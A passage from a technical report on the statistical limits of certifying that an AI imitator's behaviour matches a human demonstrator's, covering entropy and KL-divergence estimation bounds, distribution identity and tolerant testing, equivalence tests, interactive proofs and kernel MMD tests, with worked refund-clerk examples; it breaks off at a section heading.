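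An evaluator also sees the text of each episode, but the text does not help. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2017) notes that the repeat counts contain all the relevant information about entropy, because entropy does not depend on what the outcomes are called. A variation on the proof shows this. Suppose someone records M episodes of the demonstrator's behaviour on a hidden list, and a second demonstrator acts out episodes picked at random from that list. The second demonstrator's entropy is at most ln M. An evaluator who records N episodes sees real human behaviour in either case, and cannot tell the two demonstrators apart unless the same entry is picked twice. The probability of that is at most N²/(2M), or 1/(4k) if M is 2kN².

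Anyone with the list could predict the second demonstrator far better than the imitator does. McAllester and Stratos similarly write in their conclusion that they cannot rule out a superintelligent model that predicts text far better than existing ones, and they regard a lower bound on entropy as a proof that no such model exists.

The table shows how many samples it would take for the limit to reach the true entropy, assuming k = 100 and 2.5 nats per token, which is roughly the loss that Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories.

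| Behaviour | Entropy (nats) | Minimum number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10-token reply to one fixed prompt | 25 | 19,000 |
| 100-token passage | 250 | 1.4 × 10^53 |
| 10,000-token episode | 25,000 | 3 × 10^5427 |

If eight billion people each produced one episode a day for a century, the evaluator would have about 3 × 10^14 samples and could certify at most 72 of the 25,000 nats of entropy. So even for a perfect imitator, the proven upper bound on the divergence would be more than 24,900 nats.

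Only for the short reply is the theorem's minimum number of answers feasible to collect. That minimum is nineteen thousand people answering one prompt, and a real certificate would probably take far more.

### Proving that an imitator is bad

McAllester and Stratos prove a similar limit for divergence. Suppose an evaluator can calculate every probability under one distribution but has only N samples from a second. By their Theorem 3.1, any distribution-free lower bound on the KL divergence from the first to the second is at most ln N, with probability at least 1 − 4δ.

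The proof again relies on something too rare to appear reliably in the sample. We mix a 1/N share of the first distribution into the second. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N times its probability under the first distribution, so the divergence from the first distribution to the mixture is at most ln N. But with probability at least 1/4, N samples from the mixture include nothing from the added share, and then they look exactly like samples from the second distribution alone.

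An evaluator can calculate the imitator's probabilities but only has samples of the demonstrator's behaviour, so the theorem limits how large a reverse divergence they can prove. With a million human episodes, the limit is 13.8 nats. The reverse divergence is infinite in the example where the trusted coin always lands tails and the imitator lands heads with probability 0.005. But after a million tosses of the trusted coin, all tails, the evaluator can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability of heads is below about 3 in a million. This proves only that the reverse divergence is at least about 0.03 nats.

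The forward divergence has no such limit when the imitator's probabilities are available, because an evaluator can compare the imitator's loss with a better model's, as with the two OLMo2 models. The limit applies again if a company releases only the imitator's output. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, state that lower bounds on KL divergence computed from n samples of each distribution cannot exceed ln n.

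These limits do little to stop an evaluator from rejecting a bad imitator. Even 0.03 nats is 30,000 times the target of 10^-6.

### When the possible outcomes are few

Statisticians have reliable methods for estimating entropy, but their guarantees depend on M, the number of possible outcomes. The simplest method counts how often each outcome occurs and calculates the entropy of those frequencies. On average, this estimate is too low by about (M − 1)/(2n) nats for n samples. For the refund employee's three possible replies and 1,000 recorded decisions, the bias is only about 0.001 nats. When M is larger than n, the bias can be severe because the sample misses most of the outcomes.

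Valiant and Valiant showed that on the order of M/ln M samples are enough to estimate the entropy of a distribution with M outcomes, which is fewer samples than outcomes. Their method uses repeats to infer the shape of the part of the distribution that the sample missed. For example, 1,000 draws from 10,000 equally likely outcomes include less than a tenth of them, but about 50 pairs of draws match, and from that count we can estimate the number of outcomes. No two conversations in a record of long human conversations are alike, so the method has no repeats to use.

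Wu and Yang (2014), in *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation*, worked out how the number of samples depends on the accuracy. To estimate the entropy to within ε for every distribution on M outcomes, with 90 per cent probability, an evaluator needs a number of samples proportional to the larger of

(ln M)²/ε² and M/(ε ln M).

With fewer than about M/ln M samples, no method has a worst-case error that shrinks to zero as M grows.

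A 10-token reply with 25 nats of entropy must have at least e^25, or about 72 billion, possible wordings. If an evaluator somehow knew that the number of possible wordings, M, was no higher than this, a rough estimate of the entropy would take about M/ln M, or 2.9 billion, answers to the same prompt, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the error to 10^-9 nats, the share of the target for ten tokens, would take about 6 × 10^20 answers. If the evaluator knew only that the reply has ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, M could be as high as about 10^47, and even a rough estimate would take about 10^45 answers.

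*Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (Jiao, Venkat and colleagues, 2014) describes an estimator that works equally well without being told M. This is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's theorem because the estimator's error still depends on M, so an evaluator who doesn't know M cannot put an error bar on the estimate. McAllester and Stratos also point out that when there are fewer outcomes than samples, the entropy is below ln N, well within their limit.

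Stronger assumptions reduce the number of samples needed. Jiao and colleagues note that somewhat more than √M samples are enough if all outcomes are equally likely and only their number is unknown. For the 10-token reply, √M is about 270,000, but human replies are not equally likely. *Data Amplification*, a 2019 paper on estimating properties of distributions, argues that real distributions are often simple enough to need far fewer than M/ln M samples. However, the evaluator has to know in advance that the distribution is simple. *Approximating the Entropy of Large Alphabets* describes a method that needs fewer samples because it estimates the entropy only to within a constant factor. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is far too rough for the target.

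Estimating the divergence directly is harder still if both distributions are known only through samples. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that no method works for all pairs of distributions, even with only two outcomes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two words with equal probability, and the imitator uses the first word with probability either one in two million or e^(−1,000,000). In either case, a thousand samples of the imitator's output will almost certainly contain only the second word, but the forward divergence is about 6.6 nats in the first case and about 500,000 nats in the second.

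If P/Q never exceeds some known number f, estimation becomes possible. The evaluator then needs more than about M/ln M samples of the demonstrator's behaviour (and more than (ln f)²), plus more than about Mf/ln M samples of the imitator's. An evaluator who can read the imitator's probabilities does not need samples from the imitator. Bu and colleagues observe, without a rigorous proof, that if Q is known and uniform, the problem reduces to estimating the entropy of P. Even with full access to the network, the evaluator therefore remains uncertain about the humans.

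### One continuation per history

A conversation has too many possible outcomes for these methods. Working one token at a time reduces the number to 50,000 per step, but the record contains only one human continuation of almost every history.

Suppose each refund request is unique and the employee grants half of them. The employee might choose at random with equal odds each time, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per decision. Or they might follow a definite rule based on details of the request, which gives an entropy of zero because the same request would always get the same answer. If the rule is complicated enough, the records look the same in both cases. An imitator that gives each answer a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats either way, but its divergence is zero in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second, about seven billion times the allowance for one token.

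Barber (2020) proved in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that more data of this kind do not help. Suppose a method gives a confidence interval for the probability of a "yes" in each new situation, and the intervals contain the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time for every possible distribution. If no situation ever recurs exactly, the intervals must also contain the outcome itself, 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes", at least 95 per cent of the time. The method cannot predict the decisions of an employee who really does toss a coin, so at least 90 per cent of its intervals for that employee must contain both 0 and 1, however many decisions are recorded. Those intervals are useless because they cover every possible probability.

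The result changes when situations sometimes recur. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) showed that useful intervals are possible only if M, the number of situations that make up most of the probability, is well below n², where n is the number of recorded decisions. The width of the intervals is then at best proportional to M^(1/4)/√n. The paper's method uses situations that came up at least twice to check whether the average answer differs from a predicted probability by more than chance would explain. By the birthday calculation, repeats become common once n is larger than √M, even if most situations never appear in the record.

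A million refund decisions could therefore be informative if there were far fewer than a trillion kinds of request. But a conversation of 100 tokens, at 2.5 nats per token, has about 10^108 equally likely histories, and repeats would become common only with about 10^54 samples. Lee and Barber also show that knowing exactly how often each situation occurs doesn't improve the limit, because the uncertainty is about how people respond in each situation.

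Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) draw the same conclusion for trained models in *Experts Don't Cheat*. They get around this limit by collecting two independent answers to each input, since a person following a definite rule would give the same answer twice.

### Assumptions that would escape the limits

An evaluator with only one answer per history has to assume something about how people's behaviour in different situations is related. A common assumption is *smoothness*, which means that similar situations lead to similar probabilities. The evaluator can then pool answers from neighbouring situations as if they were repeated answers to the same one. Suppose d numbers describe a situation, and the probability of a response changes at most in proportion to the change in those numbers. With n samples, the best achievable error is about n^(−1/(2 + d)). Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore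 takes about 10^6 samples when d is 1 and 10^24 when d is 10. Describing a long conversation would take many more than 10 numbers.

Human responses to text are often not smooth either. Adding the word "not" to a request or changing one digit of an order number can reverse the reply. An evaluator could use a network's internal representation to decide which situations are similar, but that representation might lack the same details that the network fails to imitate. Barber and Lee also discuss earlier work showing that the evaluator has to know the degree of smoothness in advance, because estimates of it from data are generally not good enough to justify narrower intervals.

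Entropy would also be easier to estimate if each token depended only on the few tokens before it. The same histories would then recur many times in a large collection of text, and the evaluator could count the continuations. But the code lengths that Scheibner and colleagues measured kept falling as the context grew to 10,000 characters, so the assumption is false for ordinary writing. Ignoring distant context also raises the entropy estimate, so an evaluator who relied on the assumption could wrongly certify a high entropy.

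The assumption of a small, known set of outcomes is realistic for some tasks. For example, an employee who approves or rejects applications made on a standard form may face a few thousand possible combinations of entries and has two possible responses. If the form contains everything the imitator sees, and staff decide each case independently, an evaluator can estimate the entropy from records. The assumption fails if the employee has to write a letter, because the set of possible letters is very large.

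An estimate without a guarantee can still be fairly accurate. McAllester and Stratos tested this on *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and equals the difference between two entropies. They generated pairs of 128-dimensional variables with a known mutual information of 106.3 nats, then estimated each entropy by fitting a model and measuring its cross-entropy. This gave a mutual information of 104.2 nats. A method designed to give a lower bound returned 4.85 nats, the natural logarithm of 128, which was the number of samples it used at each step. On randomly shuffled pairs of news articles, however, the difference between the fitted cross-entropies was −2.4 bits, although mutual information cannot be negative. Errors of about two nats are minor for most purposes, but they are around two million times the target.

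The distributions in these proofs are unrealistic, since nobody carries on conversations by picking them from a hidden list. It is reasonable to believe that the entropy of human writing is far above 72 nats per episode, but that belief comes from knowledge of people rather than from the samples. It is probably strong enough to support a rough estimate, but not the target of 10^-6 nats, because much more ordinary regularities would matter at that scale. Suppose that once in 700,000 episodes, a choice between two words looks like a coin toss but is determined by something earlier in the conversation. If the imitator misses the connection and gives each word a probability of one half, this error alone uses up the whole allowance.

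## Testing equality and certifying closeness

Checking whether two distributions are equal can take far fewer samples than estimating either of them. In *identity testing*, the tester knows one distribution fully, has samples from the other, and must decide whether the two are equal or at least ε apart in total variation distance. This suits an evaluator who can read the network's probabilities and has records of human behaviour. If a company releases only the network's output, the evaluator has only samples from both distributions and must solve a harder problem, *closeness testing*.

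### Counting collisions

Identity testing is simplest when Q gives all k possible outcomes the same probability. The evaluator takes every pair of samples, counts the pairs that match (*collisions*), divides by the number of pairs and compares the result with 1/k. The expected fraction of matching pairs is

Σ P(x)² = 1/k + Σ (P(x) − 1/k)²,

so it is smallest when P is uniform too. If the total variation distance is at least ε, the absolute differences between P(x) and 1/k add up to at least 2ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is then at least 4ε²/k, which makes collisions at least 1 + 4ε² times as common as they would be under the uniform distribution.

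Suppose there are 10,000 outcomes and the evaluator has 2,828 samples from P, which form about four million pairs. If P is uniform, about 400 pairs match, give or take 20. If half the outcomes are three times as likely as the other half, P's total variation distance from uniform is 0.25 and about 500 pairs match, give or take 23. A threshold of 450 matching pairs therefore usually distinguishes the two cases, even though about 7,500 of the outcomes never appear in the sample.

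A set of n samples from the uniform distribution has about n²/(2k) collisions, with a standard deviation of about the square root of that number. The excess becomes detectable once n is of order √k/ε². *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2016) proved that the collision test needs only this many samples and that no other test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The best earlier analyses of the test had a worse dependence on ε. *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) shows that a single run can have a very small probability of error, whereas earlier proofs required several runs in parallel.

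Real imitators don't give all outcomes the same probability, but the evaluator can split each outcome into equally likely labels. The imitator of the refund employee grants a refund with probability 0.60, refuses with 0.25 and asks for a receipt with 0.15. The evaluator divides these replies into 12, 5 and 3 labels, so that each of the 20 labels has probability 0.05 under Q, and gives each recorded reply a random label from those for its type. The employee's own probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so two of their decisions get the same label with probability 0.0522, compared with 0.05 for two of the imitator's. Splitting leaves the total variation distance unchanged at 0.10. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar operation to reduce general identity testing to a nearly uniform case.

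### How many samples each problem takes

Splitting requires knowledge of Q, so closeness testing cannot use it in the same form. Without it, common outcomes produce so many collisions that they can hide differences among the rare ones. The number of samples needed rises to the larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε².

*Tolerant testing* is harder still. The test must accept any imitator within some smaller distance, such as ε/2, not just a perfect one. Valiant and Valiant showed that this takes about k/ln k samples when ε is fixed, and Canonne, Jain and colleagues proved that the number of samples scales as 1/ε².

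The table compares the three problems for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The second and third rows assume equally likely outcomes and 2.5 nats per token.

| Behaviour | Possible outcomes | Identity testing | Closeness testing | Tolerant testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a fixed list | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 14,000 |
| 10-token reply to one fixed prompt | 7.2 × 10^10 | 27 million | 370 million | 290 billion |
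| 100-token passage | 3.7 × 10^108 | 1.9 × 10^56 | 5.2 × 10^73 | 1.5 × 10^108 |

For the 10-token reply, identity testing takes about 27 million answers, roughly a hundredth of the 2.9 billion needed for a rough estimate of the entropy. A very large company might be able to collect that many answers to one prompt. For the 100-token passage, identity testing also takes vastly fewer samples than estimating the entropy, but it still takes 10^56 passages, which nobody could collect.

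### The cost for a particular imitator

A bound in terms of k treats all distributions on k outcomes alike, but an imitator that concentrates on a few replies is easier to test than one that spreads its probability widely. Valiant and Valiant also found the cost for each particular Q. Liu, Placidi and Rinaldi (2026), in *On Certifying Source Sampling Hardness in Quantum Generative Modeling*, apply their result to the question of whether samples can show that an unknown source of data is close to a known generative model. The number of samples must be at least of order

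(1/ε²) × (Σ Q(x)^(2/3))^(3/2).

The sum leaves out the most likely outcome and the least likely outcomes up to a total probability of 4ε. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) describes a test that achieves this bound, up to constant factors in ε.

The expression with the power of 3/2 is called the *2/3-norm* of Q. For k equally likely outcomes, it is √k, as in the collision test. For the imitator of the refund employee, it is 1.64, slightly less than √3, before any outcomes are left out.

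The norm can also be written as an entropy. The *Rényi entropy of order 2/3*, H_(2/3)(Q) = 3 ln Σ Q(x)^(2/3), is a variant of ordinary entropy that gives more weight to unlikely outcomes. Half of it is the logarithm of the norm, so if leaving out the extreme outcomes makes little difference, the cost is about

exp(H_(2/3)(Q) / 2) / ε².

The Rényi entropy of order 2/3 is never smaller than the ordinary entropy. An imitator with 250 nats of entropy per 100-token passage therefore has a norm of at least e^125, which gives 1.9 × 10^56 passages for ε = 0.1, as in the table. Leaving out the extreme outcomes hardly helps, since the trimmed norm is still about e^124 if the surprise of a passage follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 nats (3 nats per token). All these quantities depend only on the imitator, so the evaluator can estimate how many passages the test needs before collecting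 any human data.

Liu and colleagues also give a rougher bound that depends only on the probability q of the most likely outcome. The test needs at least on the order of 1/(ε²√q) human replies. If the imitator's most common 100-token reply has a probability of only 10^-20, that is at least on the order of 10^12 replies. The 2/3-norm gives a much higher figure when most replies are far rarer than the most common one.

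### The burden of proof

An ordinary significance test assumes that P and Q are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. Passing such a test means little unless the evaluator knows its *power*, the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Suppose the employee's true refund rate is 70 per cent, and an evaluator tests whether it equals the imitator's rate of 60 per cent. With 25 recorded decisions and the usual 5 per cent significance level, the test misses the difference about 84 per cent of the time. Less data means lower power, so a developer could improve the imitator's chance of passing by collecting fewer decisions.

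An *equivalence test* starts from the hypothesis that a difference is too large, and finds the difference small enough only if the data lead to rejecting that hypothesis. Drug regulators use one to decide whether a generic medicine delivers the same dose to the body as the original. They typically require the ratio of the average exposures to be between 0.80 and 1.25. The manufacturer has to reject both the hypothesis that the ratio is 0.80 or less and the hypothesis that it is 1.25 or more, each with a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level.

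Suppose the estimated ratio is 1.05, or 0.049 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.08. The estimate is 3.4 standard errors above the lower limit and 2.2 below the upper one. Both distances exceed 1.645, the critical value for a large sample, so the medicine passes. In a smaller trial with the same estimate but a standard error of 0.12, the estimate would be only 1.45 standard errors below the upper limit, and the medicine would fail. Checking whether the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within the limits gives the same decision. The interval runs from 0.92 to 1.20 in the larger trial, but extends past the upper limit to 1.28 in the smaller one.

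An evaluator might want to show that the refund imitator's refund rate is within one percentage point of the employee's. Even if the two rates are identical, the evaluator needs about 23,000 recorded decisions for the imitator to have a 90 per cent chance of passing. With a margin of 0.0007, the total variation distance that the target of 10^-6 nats allows, the evaluator needs about 4.5 million. These figures are for a single event, whereas total variation distance covers every event at once.

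Identity tests from the theory of distribution testing have known power. Whenever the distance is at least ε, they reject with a probability of at least two-thirds, and repeating the test on fresh samples about 250 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the error to one in a million. An evaluator can therefore treat a pass as evidence that the distance is below ε. However, the theory guarantees a pass only when P and Q are exactly equal. No trained network will match a human exactly, so with enough samples a test of exact equality will reject every one of them. Canonne, Jain and colleagues note that statisticians have long criticised tests of exact equality for reasons like this. For a useful certificate, the test must also reliably accept a nearly perfect imitator.

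### The price of tolerance

Canonne, Jain and colleagues worked out how the cost grows with the amount of tolerance. To accept imitators within ε₁ of the demonstrator and reject those at least ε₂ away, an evaluator needs about

√k/ε₂² + k × max(r, r²) samples, where r = ε₁/ε₂².

The second term may be too high by a factor of up to ln k, but is otherwise the best possible. The number of samples depends on ε₁/ε₂², which surprised the researchers, since one might expect it to depend on ε₁/ε₂. A very small tolerance requires no extra samples, because the first term is then larger.

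For a 10-token reply, the share of the target is 10^-9 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality keeps the total variation distance below 2.2 × 10^-5. Accepting such an imitator and rejecting any at a distance of ε₂ = 0.1 or more takes at most about 190 million answers, ignoring constant factors, which is only seven times as many as an identity test needs. But a pass shows only that the distance is below 0.1, so the imitator could still do something forbidden in almost one reply in ten. Lowering ε₂ to 0.001 raises the number of answers needed to between 2 trillion and 36 trillion.

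### Which distances can be tested

Ruling out rare disasters by testing total variation distance takes a very large number of samples. To limit forbidden events to one in a million, ε₂ would have to be 10^-6, and the test would need on the order of 1/ε₂², or a trillion, samples even with only two possible outcomes. A squared Hellinger distance of 10^-6, without the factor of one half that some authors include, gives the same protection and takes far fewer samples to test. Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright (2017), in *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?*, constructed an identity test for Hellinger distance. Their definition includes the factor of one half, so the limit becomes 5 × 10^-7 and the test would need about two million times √k samples, again ignoring constants.

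Fewer samples are needed because the total variation and Hellinger distances weigh rare events differently. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads with probability 0.5 + ε takes about 1/ε² tosses, but telling a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one with probability 2ε takes only about 1/ε. The total variation distance is ε in both cases, but the Hellinger distance is much larger in the second, where the difference is easier to detect.

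The test compares the number of times each outcome occurred, N(x), with the number the imitator predicts. For n samples it calculates

Z = Σ [(N(x) − nQ(x))² − N(x)] / (nQ(x)).

On average, Z is n times the *χ²-divergence*, Σ (P(x) − Q(x))²/Q(x), which is zero when P equals Q. If the employee's 1,000 refund decisions include 700 grants, 200 refusals and 100 requests for a receipt, while the imitator's probabilities predict 600, 250 and 150, Z is 40.7. If the employee's probabilities were the same as the imitator's, Z would average zero and typically be off by about 2.4. Outcomes to which the imitator assigns extremely low probability would make Z erratic, so the test first checks that the demonstrator rarely produces them, then leaves them out of Z.

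This test tolerates errors that are small in χ²-divergence without needing more samples. At the target level, it accepts any imitator whose χ²-divergence is at most 5 × 10^-7. When all the relative errors are small, the χ²-divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so an imitator with a quarter of the target divergence would pass.

But a harmless error can make the χ²-divergence large. Suppose the employee does something once in a billion episodes and the imitator gives it a probability of 10^-15. This adds only about 10^-8 nats to the KL divergence, a hundredth of the allowance, but it adds 0.001 to the χ²-divergence, 2,000 times the limit. The theorem no longer guarantees that the test will accept the imitator. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that a test that must accept every imitator with a small KL divergence needs at least about k/ln k samples. This surprised them because the two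 divergences are similar for small errors.

The table summarises their results for identity testing, with constant factors omitted.

| The test must accept if | The test must reject if | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| P = Q | Total variation is at least ε | √k/ε² |
| χ²-divergence is at most ε² | Hellinger distance is at least ε | √k/ε² |
| KL divergence is below a small constant | Total variation is above a larger constant | At least k/ln k |
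| P = Q | KL divergence is at least ε² | No finite number is enough |

The impossibility result in the last row has a short proof. Suppose the imitator is a coin that always lands tails, and the demonstrator is a coin that either always lands tails or lands heads with a tiny probability δ. In the second case the forward KL divergence is infinite, but an evaluator needs about 1/δ tosses to notice. Since δ can be as small as we like, no fixed number of tosses is enough. The result depends on Q, and if Q is uniform, about √k samples are enough to test KL divergence as well.

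If the evaluator has only samples of the imitator's output, even tolerating a small χ²-divergence raises the number of samples needed to at least about k/ln k. This is another reason for a developer to give evaluators access to the network's probabilities.

The *ℓ2 distance*, one of the measures Daskalakis and colleagues studied, is the square root of the sum of squared differences in probability. It takes about 1/ε² samples however large k is. It is not very informative for long texts, because each one is so improbable. If the demonstrator chooses evenly among a million replies and the imitator among a million entirely different ones, the ℓ2 distance is only 0.0014, although the total variation distance is 1.

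For episodes of 10,000 tokens with 25,000 nats of entropy, the Hellinger test would need about 10^5435 episodes. Such tests are practical only for short replies or decisions with few possible outcomes.

### Restricting the alternatives

The test needs many samples because it has to rule out every distribution that differs from Q, however contrived. The number has little to do with how complicated Q is. Liu and colleagues point out that a computer can easily generate uniformly random bits, but an evaluator needs about 2^(n/2) samples to certify that an unknown source of n-bit strings is uniform. If the bits are guaranteed to be independent, the evaluator only has to estimate how often each bit is 1, and the number of samples grows polynomially with n. Words in a conversation depend heavily on one another, so no similar guarantee is plausible for them.

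A weaker assumption is that a computer program could produce the demonstrator's behaviour in a reasonable amount of time. *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) shows that polynomially many samples are enough to verify any efficiently generated distribution, even if the samples depend on one another. The tests above require independent samples.

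Verification may still take an impractical amount of computation. Cavalar and colleagues proved that no efficient procedure can verify a distribution with substantial entropy if *one-way functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptographers believe they exist. The proof replaces the random choices in a program with the output of a *pseudorandom generator*, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. The new program's output distribution is far from the original, but no efficient verifier can detect the change.

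The theorem is also asymptotic. It describes how the number of samples grows for sufficiently long strings, but gives no figure for a particular length. A rough calculation suggests that a human demonstrator would require a very large number. If the demonstrator could be any program of up to 10^15 bits, the logarithm of the number of alternatives would be about 7 × 10^14. Ruling out every alternative at a total variation distance of 0.1 or more would then take on the order of 7 × 10^16 samples. This is far fewer than 10^5435, but nobody could collect that many episodes or check them against all those programs.

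### Help from an untrusted prover

Help from someone who knows more than the evaluator might reduce the number of samples the evaluator needs. In an *interactive proof*, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* of a claim, and the verifier asks questions meant to catch lies. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur applied this idea to distributions in 2018. In their setting, the prover knows the whole distribution P, while the verifier has only samples from it. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least two-thirds, and no prover may convince it of a false one with probability greater than one-third.

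Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) found in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that a prover can easily demonstrate that two distributions are far apart. In the refund example, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose whether to show the prover a real decision by the employee or one generated by the imitator. The prover then guesses which it is. The best strategy is to guess "employee" if the refund is granted and "imitator" if it is refused, which is right with probability ½ × 0.70 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.55. In general, the best possible success rate is (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance. If the distributions were identical, no strategy could do better than 0.50.

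A thousand rounds are enough to distinguish fairly reliably between success rates of 55 and 50 per cent. The number of rounds depends on the distances involved but not on k, so the method works equally well for entire conversations. A critic can show that an imitator is bad without knowing P exactly. Any method of guessing that succeeds often enough is sufficient, because no method could achieve that success rate if the distributions were close.

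A developer who wants to prove that an imitator is close to its demonstrator gets much less help. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues recall an argument by Chiesa and Gur that verifying even uniformity takes on the order of √k samples, whatever the prover does. Suppose a protocol used fewer. If P equals Q, an honest prover's answers depend only on Q, which the verifier knows, so the verifier could compute those answers and run the protocol without a prover. The protocol would still reject when P is far from Q, because it must resist every prover strategy, including giving these answers. This would be an identity test that uses fewer than √k samples, which is impossible. The argument also applies to several provers who all know the same distribution.

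The prover can still reduce the number of samples needed for tolerant testing. Without help, testing whether a distribution is close to uniform or far from it takes about k/ln k samples. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues cite a protocol by Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum that lowers this to about √k. If a similar reduction held for the imitator's distribution, the number of answers needed for a 10-token reply could fall from hundreds of billions to tens of millions. But the honest prover in these protocols knows the probability of every possible human reply, which no developer knows. Even with such a prover, the verifier would need more than 10^54 samples for a 100-token passage.

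## Kernel two-sample tests in high dimensions

Collision tests depend on exact matches, but two long conversations almost never match exactly. A *kernel* replaces the exact match with a degree of similarity. For samples that are lists of numbers, the most common choice is the *Gaussian kernel*,

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2g²),

where |x − y| is the distance between two samples and the *bandwidth* g sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Identical samples have a similarity of 1, and samples many bandwidths apart have a similarity close to 0.

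The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between the two. If X and X′ are independent samples from P, and Y and Y′ are independent samples from Q, then

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where E denotes an average. With a kernel that is 1 for identical samples and 0 for all others, this is the squared ℓ2 distance, which can be tiny even when P and Q never produce the same reply.

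A kernel implicitly turns each sample into a possibly infinite list of features. MMD is the distance between the average feature lists of P and Q (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, 2016). For some kernels, including the Gaussian, it is zero only when P equals Q. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an equivalent definition that explains the name, in which MMD is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among functions whose size, as measured by the kernel, is at most 1. With a Gaussian kernel, jagged functions count as large, so MMD responds mainly to differences that show up in the averages of smooth functions.

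### A test on eight replies

From n samples x₁, x₂, … of the demonstrator's behaviour and m samples y₁, y₂, … of the imitator's, the unbiased estimate of MMD² is

Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / n(n − 1) + Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / m(m − 1) − 2 Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / nm,

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of a sample with itself.

Suppose four of the refund employee's replies have 1, 2, 3 and 4 sentences, and four of the imitator's have 5, 6, 7 and 8. The *median heuristic*, the usual way to choose the bandwidth, bases it on the median distance between all pairs in the pooled sample. In one common version, 2g² equals the square of that median, which is 3 here, so 2g² is 9. The average similarity is 0.72 among the employee's replies, 0.72 among the imitator's and 0.26 between the two groups. The estimate is therefore 0.72 + 0.72 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.92.

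The evaluator runs a *permutation test* to find out whether 0.92 is more than chance would produce. If P and Q were equal, the labels "employee" and "imitator" would be arbitrary, and any other division of the eight replies into two groups of four would be just as likely. There are 70 such divisions, and their estimates average exactly zero. Only the actual division and the same division with the labels swapped reach 0.92, and the next highest value is 0.50. The probability of an estimate this high if P and Q were equal is therefore 2/70, or about 3 per cent, so the test rejects equality at the 5 per cent level. With larger samples, the evaluator uses a few hundred random divisions instead of all of them.

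Like other tests that presume equality, this one says little when it finds no difference unless its power is known.

### The same divergence in more dimensions

A Gaussian kernel compares texts as lists of numbers, and a useful description of a text may need hundreds or thousands of numbers. The test loses power as the length of these lists, the *dimension* d, increases.

Two bell-shaped distributions show the effect exactly. Let P be N(0, I), meaning that each of the d coordinates is an independent standard normal variable. Let Q be the same distribution shifted by a vector μ. The KL divergence is |μ|²/2 in either direction, whatever the dimension. Averaging the kernel over both distributions gives

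MMD² = 2 [g² / (g² + 2)]^(d/2) × [1 − exp(−|μ|² / (2(g² + 2)))].

Suppose the human and imitator samples come from d-dimensional Gaussians with identity covariance, whose means are a distance of 1 apart. The KL divergence between them is 0.5 nats for every d. In high dimensions, squared distances between samples are close to 2d, so the median heuristic sets the Gaussian kernel's squared bandwidth, g², to about d. MMD² then falls from 0.033 at d = 10 to 0.0004 at d = 1,000. If the evaluator keeps g² at 10 instead, MMD² falls exponentially with d, to about 2 × 10^-41 at d = 1,000.

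A shrinking MMD² would be no harder to detect if the sampling noise shrank equally fast. Gao and Shao (2021), in *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, show that when P equals Q, the variance of the estimate with n samples on each side is about 8V/n², where V depends on the kernel and the distribution. The table applies this formula to the Gaussian example with n = 100.

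| Dimension | MMD² with g² = d | Standard deviation of the noise | MMD² divided by noise | The same ratio with g² = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.0032 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0010 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.00037 | 0.00033 | 1.1 | 0.0025 |

With the median bandwidth, the ratio in high dimensions is roughly n|μ|²/√(8d). At the 5 per cent level, a test with 100 samples on each side detects the shift about 90 per cent of the time when d is 100, but only about 30 per cent of the time when d is 1,000.

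If the direction of μ were known, a test that compared the two averages along that direction alone would be much more sensitive. With 100 samples on each side, the difference would be seven standard deviations, whatever the dimension. For a 90 per cent chance of detection at d = 1,000, this test would need about 18 samples on each side, while the MMD test, which is not given the direction, needs about 280.

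A divergence of 0.5 nats is also half a million times the target of 10^-6 nats. A shift at the target has |μ|² = 2 × 10^-6. At d = 1,000, about 130 million samples on each side would be needed for MMD² to reach three times the noise.

### Fair alternatives

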